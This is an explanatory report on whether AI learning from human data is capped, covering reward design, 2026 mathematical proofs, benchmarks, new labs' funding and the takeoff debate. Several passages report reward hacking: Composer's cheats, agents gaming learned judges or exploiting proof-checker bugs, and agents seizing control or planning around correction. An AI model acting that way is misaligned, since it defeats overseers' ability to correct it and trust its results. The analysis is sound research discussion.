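He also considered a reward that covers only the next hour, which would give an agent much less reason to seize control. But it would also remove the agent's ability to pursue long-term goals, which Silver and Sutton want and which Byrnes agrees general intelligence probably needs.

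Silver and Sutton could reply in three ways. First, their network need not be a weighted sum of a fixed list of measurements. It receives all of the agent's interactions with the user and the world, so it could learn that a perfectly regular step count at three in the morning is not walking. But each such correction blocks only one way of gaming the reward, and the agent can look for another.

Another reply is to write the reward in ordinary language. *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up by Byrnes, predicts that such failures will return in RL agents because their reward functions are written in code. A rubric can instead include a criterion such as "the user is actually fitter, and healthy", which a language model trained on human writing can interpret fairly well. But the agent would then be optimising against a model's judgement, and Gao and colleagues showed that true quality falls if the agent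 optimises hard enough. Byrnes had already made the general point that putting a learning system inside the reward changes how an agent games it but doesn't stop the gaming.

They reply that people can correct a bad reward as they go. Silver has said that an agent making too many paperclips would cause distress, notice it, and shift to a different combination of signals. Cursor's experience supports this for current agents, since its staff found both of Composer's cheats and changed the reward. But it doesn't show that correction would work on the kind of agent Byrnes worries about, which could plan around it.

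Silver and Sutton only sketch the scheme, so Byrnes is right that the problem is unsolved. The two sides disagree about whether developers can safely solve it by trial and error while agents get more capable.

### Rewards that arrive years later

Some outcomes take too long for these methods. Patel gave the example of founding a company, where the payoff may come only once, after ten years. Sutton's answer was a value function trained by temporal difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. In an invented example, a founder estimates a 1 per cent chance of a billion-dollar sale, which gives the company an expected value of 10 million dollars. Winning a first large customer raises the chance to 2 per cent. The value function's estimate rises by 10 million dollars, and that increase rewards the work that won the customer, nine years before any sale.

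The answer works once the estimates are good, but the agent needs data to learn them from. TD-Gammon learned its estimates from hundreds of thousands of complete games. An agent can't found hundreds of thousands of companies, so it would need to learn from records of other people's companies or from shorter projects that resemble parts of the job.

Patel also doubted that a single value could convey everything a person learns in a new job. Sutton replied that the agent learns from all its sensations, not just the reward, and uses them to build a model of what its actions lead to. The reward, he said, is a small but crucial part of that model. This answers the concern about how much an agent can learn from rare rewards, but not whether its estimates of long-term success are right.

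The other half of Byrnes's objection is that those estimates can be wrong. An agent that plans ahead compares plans by its value function, because the reward arrives only after it has acted, and the value function can differ from the reward. People avoid addictive drugs that their brains would reward, since they have learned to value a future without addiction. Byrnes points out that whoever designed the reward would see this as disobedience. An agent could likewise come to value something that its designers never rewarded.

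### Which work has a usable reward in late 2026

Proofs, calculations and code with good tests still provide the clearest rewards. Forecasts of events that resolve within weeks can also be scored exactly, but it takes hundreds of questions to distinguish a good forecaster from a slightly worse one.

Products with many users who react quickly, such as code completion, produce plenty of reward data. Their developers have to keep checking for reward hacking, and the data measure what users accept, which is not always what helps them.

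For summaries, chat and written advice, rewards based on comparisons and rubrics can train a model to do better than the examples it imitated. These rewards become unreliable when training pushes the model towards answers that the judges never saw or can't assess. A laboratory experiment gives a measured result instead of a judgment, but each one takes time and money.

Teaching a child for a year, caring for a patient with a chronic illness and running a company all produce measurements, but these come late, have many causes and are often easy to game. Even Cursor, which gets an enormous amount of feedback, was still adapting its method in 2026 to tasks where the user checks in only every few hours.

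## 2025 to 2026: have language models levelled off near expert performance?

If human data sets a ceiling, a language model's ability should rise as developers add text and computation, then flatten out near the level of the people who wrote the text. To test this, researchers would need several successive models and a scale that extends well past the best person, as Go ratings do. Within a day of training, AlphaGo Zero's rating passed that of the network trained on human games, and it kept climbing. Few tests of language models have a scale that extends well past the best person.

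### Why many tests stop at human level

Most tests compare a model's answers with a key that people wrote. In an invented example, a panel of doctors writes the key to 100 yes-or-no questions and gets eight of them wrong. A typical expert gets 15 wrong, including six that the panel also got wrong.

| Who takes the test | Answers that are really right | Score against the panel's key |
|---|---|---|
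| Typical expert | 85 | 89 |
| System that is always right | 100 | 92 |
| System that copies the panel perfectly | 92 | 100 |

The flawless system scores only three points higher than the expert and lower than the copier. As models improve, their scores level off in the low nineties even if their ability keeps rising. Similarly, in Go, AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the network trained on human games, despite being a much stronger player.

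Even with a correct answer key, a test score can't exceed 100 per cent, so two models of very different ability can both get full marks. Open problems can also produce ties. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models write and revise programs, and keeps the ones that a scoring program rates highest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Some of the 36 matched solutions may already be the best possible, so the ties aren't clear evidence of a plateau at human level. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought that an expert could have found any one of the results in a few months.

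A proof of an unsolved problem avoids these limits, because nobody has the answer in advance and a program can check the argument.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem asks whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition mentions at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers had found faster methods, but in the worst case each extra variable still multiplied the time by about 1.3. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that some such factor above 1 is unavoidable. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time is exponential. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard.

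On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that one of its models had found, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Both algorithms take 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were n/log₂ n, for example, it would be about a tenth of n for a thousand variables and a twentieth of n for a million.

Both refutations have proofs in Lean. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist, checked what OpenAI's Lean proof states and found that it is a correct version of the result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

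The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The algorithm matters here because the models' training text mostly treated the hypothesis as true, so a system that reproduced what computer scientists write would have repeated their mistake.

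Similarly, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people probably made little progress on an earlier conjecture, which an OpenAI model refuted, because they believed it.

### Linear programming and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that its AI had found. A linear programming problem might be to find a factory's most profitable mix of products, given limited materials and labour. Computers have solved such problems efficiently for decades, but the number of steps in earlier efficient methods depends partly on how many digits the numbers have. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and limits there are, and grows no faster than some fixed power of them.

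The same release included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which passed checking in Lean. The factory's possible mixes form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and the widely used simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges always joins any two corners. Because it is false, any method that only walks along the edges will sometimes take far too long. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, calls this and strongly polynomial linear programming the field's two big open problems.

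### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros (points where the function equals zero) of the zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, under which all the zeros lie at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts had already worked through that proof.

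On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

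1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the file.

Two of those checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of them, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) why they were needed. AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be the mathematical equivalent of Composer's broken commands. Breitner has seen no agent try this unasked, but the risk also matters for training, because a flawed checker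 would reward false proofs.

A Lean check establishes only the theorem stated in Lean. An earlier OpenAI result showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the result's Lean proof did not correspond to its written proof. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that a Lean check is still a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

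Few people expected mathematics to move this fast. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

### Dividing the credit

The laboratories have disclosed more about how these models searched than about how they were trained. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. That is about 10 million words, or nearly 30 years of writing at 1,000 words a day. The statement does not describe the model's training. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model behind the Navier–Stokes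 proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The effort began on 1 September, and OpenAI announced the proof a week later. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the effort used 10,000 autonomous agents.

Human guidance varied just as much. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once (706 by Williams's count, 377 by Quanta's), most of them from a single prompt. By contrast, Alpöge worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because this proof came from an expert and a model working together, the 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

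Pretraining probably supplied many of the ideas used in these proofs. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which few people could know in full. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said of the earlier conjecture that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new but had "executed like an amazing mathematician". Scientific American described another AI proof as a combination of methods that people had already tried. The small model that answered questions by joining facts from two experts did something similar on a far smaller scale.

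The contribution of reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to estimate, and researchers already disagreed about whether RL creates abilities or sharpens existing ones. To measure its contribution, a laboratory would have to test a model before and after RL on the same problems, with the same number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did with competition problems. AlphaEvolve improved on known solutions without changing the language model's weights, which shows that search can improve results without further training.

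These results therefore don't refute the strict ceiling claim, which concerns systems that learn only from human data. They do show that systems built on language models can go beyond what humanity knew. But they provide little evidence about learning from the physical world, since Sutton considers mathematics closer to planning with known rules.

### Work that people grade

Models did much worse on ordinary professional work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

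In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so using such a model to grade its own attempts during training would reward the weaker work.

A shared ceiling does not easily explain the gap between the two models. If human data held every model at one level, models with similar benchmark scores should also do about equally well at work, but one developer's model did much better than the other's on Epoch's tasks.

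*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research judgement more directly. A model picks the better of two AI safety research proposals, and the test compares its choices on 92 pairs with experts' labels. In August 2026 the best model agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for people.

A model guessing at random would match 46 pairs on average, and 55 or more about one time in 25. Since 60 per cent was the best of several scores, the model may have had little skill at the task. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

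TASTE has the same flaw as the panel's answer key, because experts' opinions decide the right answers. If experts disagree on nearly a quarter of pairs, a judge better than all of them might also score around 77. But that can't explain a score near 50, because a better judge would still agree with the experts on the easy pairs. Newer models did not score higher on TASTE, although they had plenty of room to improve, unlike on tests where scores flatten out at human level.

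### Forecasting

Forecasting falls between these cases. Models can learn from how events eventually turn out, but some events are unpredictable. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average squared error of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for top human forecasters, where lower is better. It extrapolated that models would match the top forecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

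Matching the best human forecasters would not show that models had stopped improving. Suppose a perfect forecaster, who knew the true chance of every event, would get a hypothetical score of 0.070 on the same questions. A model would improve by 0.020 in catching up with the best people, but could then improve by only 0.011 more. Its curve would flatten just above human level even if its forecasts became as good as possible.

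Nobody knows how close the best people are to that limit. In a 2026 discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that chaotic systems are equally intractable for people and AI. Another replied that human forecasters are unlikely to have reached the limit already. A third pointed out that nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but that six-day forecasts have improved greatly since 1990. DeepMind's hurricane model supports the second reader's view, because it predicts storms' paths better than professional forecasters do.

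The same discussion mentions a trader on the prediction market Kalshi whose AI had taken the easy profits, and who was starting to face competitors with similar AIs. That suggests AI can beat the crowd on some questions, but not necessarily the best forecasters. Market prices are also a rough standard for judging forecasts. A professional trader in the discussion noted that if buyers offer 20 per cent and sellers ask for 80, the market's prediction is unclear.

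The top human forecasters did badly on mathematics. Williams reports that they had given a 10 per cent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. A single surprise is weak evidence against that forecast, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

### A ceiling that lifts where answers can be checked

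These results fit the view that human data keeps models near expert level, and that RL takes them further only where a program can check the answers. The superhuman results all involve formal proofs or measured outcomes. Anthropic's experiment with nine Claude agents also fits this view. The agents did far better than human researchers at a safety problem when a server scored their attempts, whereas the models that took TASTE could barely tell good safety proposals from worse ones.

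But besides supplying a reward, checking lets a search discard wrong attempts and lets outsiders recognise a success. If a model wrote a better business strategy than any person could, it would take years to confirm. So part of the pattern reflects where people can detect superhuman work. That does not explain why models fell well short of Epoch's standard for its staff, because human readers could judge that work well.

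The view also predicts that a model held back by human data should end up close to the people it learned from, but on Epoch's tasks and TASTE the models did worse. One possible reason is that finished texts leave out how a researcher chose between ideas or decided which finding mattered. If so, human data would keep models below expert level on these tasks, and better records of how researchers make these choices might help as much as RL.

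Predicting the results of experiments is another case that counts against a ceiling near expert performance. On BrainBench, general language models that had learned mostly by predicting text outperformed experts, and a much smaller model trained only on neuroscience papers, without any RL, matched them. But the results sections of scientific papers partly record what happened in the world, so this is stronger evidence against a ceiling on learning from text than against a ceiling on copying people's judgement.

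### Uneven progress without a ceiling

The alternative is that models have no general ceiling and improve faster at some things than at others. Mathematics in 2026 is the best evidence for this. In May, OpenAI announced the first AI solution to a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed exactly six months later. Claude could not prove the hypothesis in August, but by November, with Alpöge's help, it could. A claim made that spring that models had levelled off at the ability of a good research mathematician would have been wrong by the autumn.

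Some of that rise came from using more compute on each problem. Ten thousand agents can try far more approaches than one, so the curve of results does not measure the ability of a single model. But more attempts help only if the model is good enough for some of them to succeed.

Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend much beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, and imagines AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. If progress is merely uneven, wedding planning should still improve with each generation of models, perhaps slowly. Of the studies here, only the rerun of TASTE directly compares older and newer models, and the newer ones did no better. But three months and 92 pairs are too little to establish that judgement has stopped improving. Epoch's study gives one set of scores, so it can't show a trend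 either way.

### Abilities that may stay missing

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's plan for correcting rewards, holds that language models will always lack some important abilities. In 2023 he called this an expected plateau, but in June 2026 he wrote that he regretted the word "plateau", though he stood by the argument. He compares language models to chess programs. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, with no sign of a plateau, but no amount of progress at chess will let such programs take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and remain bad at others that matter a great deal.

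He also explains how a test could show a plateau anyway. If half the questions are chess puzzles and half are sports trivia, a chess program will stop at 50 per cent however strong it becomes. Broad benchmarks average many subjects in this way, so a flat or rising score can hide rapid progress in some subjects and none in others.

A critic objected that developers no longer use language models in their original form, but train them with RL in many environments. Byrnes replied that by 2026 the term "language model" includes such training, and that he expects the gaps to remain even with much more of it. He therefore disagrees with the view that RL will raise the performance ceiling wherever developers can find a good reward.

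His example of a lasting gap is the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. He expects language models to help with it about as much as useful software does, and to remain worse at it than people. The mathematical results do not refute this, because people had already stated the 3-SAT and Riemann problems exactly and a program could verify a solution. Someone inventing a new way for machines to learn has to decide what the problem is and which ideas deserve years of work. TASTE tests a small part of that skill, and its results are the best evidence for his view.

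But they are evidence about the models of 2026, and Byrnes's claim is about all future ones. He has not published a full argument for it and does not plan to. One participant in the discussion agreed with his description of current models but thought companies could reach general intelligence within several years by gradually changing them. Until Byrnes says which part of the training or design makes the gaps permanent, his claim that language models will never close them rests largely on his judgement.

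## 2025 to 2026: how money and researchers moved between the approaches

Since late 2025, Silver, LeCun and Sutton have each left an employer to start a company based on their own view of how machines should learn. Investors gave two of those companies more than a billion dollars each. The laboratories that build language models spent a growing share of their much larger budgets on reinforcement learning (RL), but they still started from models pretrained on human text.

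### Ineffable Intelligence

Google DeepMind told its staff in January 2026 that Silver was leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally returned. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the investor Geordie Rose had set up Ineffable Intelligence in London two months before Silver became a director in January.

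In April, Ineffable Intelligence raised 1.1 billion dollars in a seed round, a new company's first large sale of shares. Cooley, the law firm that advised it, gives a valuation of 5.1 billion dollars, including the new money, in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google joined it. Quartz (2026) repeats a report that Nvidia's venture arm invested at least 250 million dollars. The government-owned British Business Bank invested 20 million, as Muvija M reported for Reuters.

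A June announcement by Google Cloud (2026) describes the company's plan in more detail. The company hopes to build a "superlearner" that will begin with basic movement and go on to rediscover language, science and mathematics, all "without relying on human data". Google will supply one of the largest clusters of its machines that use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The announcement gives no price.

In September, Ineffable hired six people and gave them the title of cofounder. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. In *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, Constantin (2026) interprets the hires as an attempt to rebuild that team and says the company plans to build agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds.

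AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for this plan because it did so badly without human games. Ineffable is counting on better algorithms and more computation to remove that obstacle. Oh has some reason for confidence, as first author of the work on DiscoRL, a program that discovered new RL algorithms. But the company also needs simulated worlds rich enough to teach an agent skills that are useful outside them. If people build those worlds, Sutton's objection to simulators applies to Silver's company as much as to the language-model labs.

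Constantin noted in September that Ineffable had no product. By early December it had apparently published no research paper either.

### LeCun's company

LeCun announced his departure from Meta in November 2025. By mid-December, before his new company had launched, he was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about 3.5 billion dollars (Smith, 2025). The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, closed its round in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised 1.03 billion dollars at a valuation of 3.5 billion before the new money, so about 4.5 billion after it. This was Europe's largest seed round until Ineffable's, seven weeks later. Investors in each round received a little over a fifth of the company.

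AMI launched with about a dozen employees in Paris, New York, Singapore and Montreal, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran the French start-up Nabla, is chief executive, and LeCun chairs the board.

AMI trains its models mainly on visual data. In a statement quoted by the Singapore Economic Development Board, the company says the models will predict "how actions lead to consequences" and use those predictions to plan. Its approach therefore relies mainly on observation, while Ineffable's relies on an agent's own experience. Success for either company would weaken the case for starting from language models, but also the case for the other company's plan.

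LeCun has released more research since the launch, including the October study with Randall Balestriero, but that study does not show a system that plans well in unfamiliar places.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton thinks current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas" (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each moment of experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it.

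The company intends to stay small. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the team might grow to "a handful or two or three" people, because everyone it hires has to share an unusual view of the problem. The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since just storing that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton argues that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months and so improves about 100-fold in ten years, which makes the task for now to build an agent that runs on 2,000 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre could run half a million of these. Reaching 20 watts in ten years depends on the doubling continuing, and no one has built the 2,000-watt version.

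Oak Lab has published one early result, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes. It concerns the separate step sizes that Sutton sees as part of the cure for forgetting. In his original 1992 method, called IDBD, a weight's step size α changes after each error:

new α = α × e^(θ · g · h)

Here g is the correction computed from the latest error, h is a running record of the weight's recent corrections, and θ is a small constant. If a weight's corrections keep pointing the same way, g and h have the same sign and its steps grow. If they keep reversing, which happens when the weight is fitting noise, its steps shrink. Sutton and Javed extended the method to neural networks and report that it learns the real pattern in data where standard gradient descent also fits the noise. The result concerns an algorithm for adjusting weights and does not show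 that an agent can learn a job.

### The shift inside the language-model laboratories

Until 2023, developers improved language models mostly by scaling up pretraining. Ord wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that OpenAI increased the scale of pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model.

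When the shift began, spending on RL was tiny compared with spending on training models to imitate human data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on RL, and that raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A few developers have since released figures for comparing the two.

| Model | RL or post-training compared with pretraining | Where the figure comes from |
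|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | about 5% | calculated from DeepSeek's costs of 0.29 and 5.6 million dollars |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about equal | read from a chart by its developer, xAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | over 10% | stated by DeepSeek |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | over 100% | stated by Cursor |

The table does not show a steady rise, and its figures don't all measure quite the same thing. Post-training includes fine-tuning on examples as well as RL. Digital Applied (2026) wrote in May that Cursor was the only laboratory to have said plainly that post-training used more computation than pretraining. SemiAnalysis judges that the large laboratories are concentrating on scaling RL, but those laboratories do not publish how they divide their computation.

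RL's share of spending also differs from its share of operations. Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's top speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 per cent in RL, where the model spends much of its time writing answers. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation in RL costs twice as much as one in pretraining. Developers can also reuse one pretrained model many times, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so comparing the two stages for a single release can understate RL's share of the total.

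Epoch estimates that final training runs also make up only a minority of what developers spend on computing for research. Much of the rest goes to experiments. Sholto Douglas, an RL researcher at Anthropic, says in a podcast quoted by Transformer that a laboratory wants to be sure of its algorithm before it commits to a long pretraining run. Outsiders can't tell how many of those experiments concern RL. The figures do show that RL has gone from an inexpensive last step to a major cost for some developers, all of whom still begin with pretraining.

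### Paying for places to practise

Training a language model with RL requires an environment in which the model can act. An environment typically combines a working copy of some software, such as an online shop, with a set of tasks and a program that checks whether the model has completed them. Specialist companies now build these environments and sell them to the laboratories. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments over the following year.

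If the report is right, one laboratory considered spending about as much on environments in a year as Ineffable raised in total. These purchases don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute, because the model learns from its own actions, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but people choose the tasks, build the software and write the tests. Javed's complaint that synthetic data depends on human experts also applies to these environments. Environments for ordinary office software are easier to build than ones for work whose results take months to appear, so the market can grow quickly without covering the tasks where rewards are hardest to find.

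### The sums side by side

Fortune (2026) reported in February on two other newcomers besides Ineffable and AMI: Adaption Labs, which raised 50 million dollars to build models that adapt cheaply to the task at hand, and Core Automation, which the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded to pursue continual learning. Thinking Machines Lab raised the largest seed round of all, 2 billion dollars, according to Fortune (2026) in March. Its first product helps customers fine-tune language models.

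Computing capacity is the easiest thing to compare across the laboratories. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. By one outside estimate, a gigawatt of 2026 hardware costs an AI company about 10 billion dollars a year.

| Item | Billions of dollars | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaption Labs, seed round | 0.05 | announced |
| AMI Labs, seed round | 1.03 | announced |
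| Ineffable Intelligence, seed round | 1.1 | announced |
| Anthropic, environments for a year | over 1 | reported as under discussion |
| Thinking Machines Lab, seed round | 2 | announced |
| One gigawatt of computing for a year | about 10 | outside estimate |
| OpenAI's 2025 capacity for a year, at that price | about 19 | calculated from the estimate |

Adaption Labs, AMI and Ineffable raised about 2.2 billion dollars in their three rounds. That would pay for six weeks of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, although OpenAI uses much of its capacity to serve customers, and a start-up's seed money has to last for years.

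The newcomers can rent computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Ineffable is therefore limited more by money than by the supply of chips. Oak Lab needs little money and few chips if its founders are right about efficiency.

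### Why the money proves little

Investors could value Ineffable at 5.1 billion dollars without thinking that Silver is probably right. Suppose the company would be worth a trillion dollars if it beat the language-model laboratories and nothing if it failed. An investor who wanted only to break even on average would need to believe it had about a 0.5 per cent chance of success, and one who wanted ten times the money back on average would need to believe it had about a 5 per cent chance.

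Some investors also gain whichever side wins. Nvidia invested in both Ineffable and AMI and sells chips to the laboratories they hope to overtake. Google invested in Ineffable and rents it computers while also developing Gemini. The British government wants AI companies in Britain, which is a reason to back Silver even if he is unlikely to succeed.

The laboratories' spending is not much better as evidence for language models. Javed argues that any new approach will perform worse before it performs better, and that a company locked into a product can't accept that. This would explain why the laboratories keep pretraining even if they were wrong to. It would also explain why Oak Lab has little to show, so for some years Sutton and Javed could use it to discount poor results. But the laboratories run many experiments and would have strong commercial reasons to take a cheaper route to the same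 ability if they saw one, so their choice to keep pretraining is modest evidence that nobody inside them has found one so far.

Researchers give something up when they change jobs, so their moves are slightly more informative than an investment. But Silver, LeCun and Sutton held these views long before they founded companies, so their departures are little more than further evidence that they are sincere.

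### What a result would look like

Far stronger evidence would be a system that matched language models across a broad set of tasks without training on human text or on data generated by a model trained on it. Generated data must be excluded because human knowledge can enter through it, as it did when Gemini translated AlphaProof's practice problems.

The closest published attempt, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), is very small. It trains two networks, both starting from random weights. The generator writes short programs for a simple computer that can in principle run any program. The learner is trained to predict the programs' output one byte at a time, with the same loss that language models use.

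RL teaches the generator which programs to write. Rewarding it for output that the learner predicts badly would fail, because random bytes are always hard to predict and there is nothing in them to learn. The reward is instead

r = |Σ gᵢ Pᵢ Δᵢ|

where gᵢ measures how the output would change weight i of the learner, Δᵢ is how far that weight has moved over the second half of training so far, and Pᵢ is a scaling factor. In an invented example with two weights and P equal to 1, the learner has recently moved by 2 and 0. A program whose output calls for changes of 0.5 and 0.1 earns 1.0. One that the learner has already mastered, calling for 0.01 and 0, earns 0.02. Random output that calls for 0 and 0.9 earns nothing, since it pulls the learner in a direction where it has made no progress.

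The generator found programs that print Fibonacci numbers and powers of three. The learner, which had seen no real data, became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as Cowsik and colleagues used more computation. Training on randomly chosen programs improved it much more slowly. Training on a hand-designed artificial grammar worked better for text and code but worse for images and sound. With enough examples in its context, the learner could also reverse strings almost perfectly and learn to add.

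Cowsik and colleagues chose some of their training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA, so a little information about real data influenced the training. Their networks had fewer than 25 million weights, about 1/16,000 as many as the largest Llama 3.1. No amount of training on these programs could teach a system which city is the capital of France, because nothing in the programs depends on it. The researchers suggest using the method alongside human data, and say that facts about a particular world have to come from interaction with that world.

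Ineffable would have to supply that interaction. The AlphaStar veterans it has hired could run a useful early test by training a program to grandmaster level at StarCraft II without any human games. Success would show that their methods can now overcome the exploration problem that stopped them in 2019, though not that an agent can learn language or science this way.

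## 2017 to 2026: what each answer implies for timelines and speed of improvement

Investors in Ineffable and AMI are betting on how machines will learn. Anyone who forecasts when AI will match people is making the same kind of bet, though less openly. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a forecaster can expect AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. Many of the largest gaps between forecasts come from such assumptions about learning.

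### AlphaGo Zero and the takeoff debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about how abruptly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an outcome nicknamed "foom". Hanson thought broad ability depends on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, so no single system could get far ahead.

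In October 2017, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program became stronger than human players without using the knowledge of Go they had built up over centuries. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and one laboratory had built it. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to playing at a level no human could match. They had done so without redesigning themselves, the mechanism Yudkowsky had stressed in the debate. He admitted that he would have bet against such speed.

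Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed game in which a program can practise against itself. Hanson's side could still argue that some facts about the wider world take a long time to learn, however fast a machine thinks. Yudkowsky wanted them to write that assumption down, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

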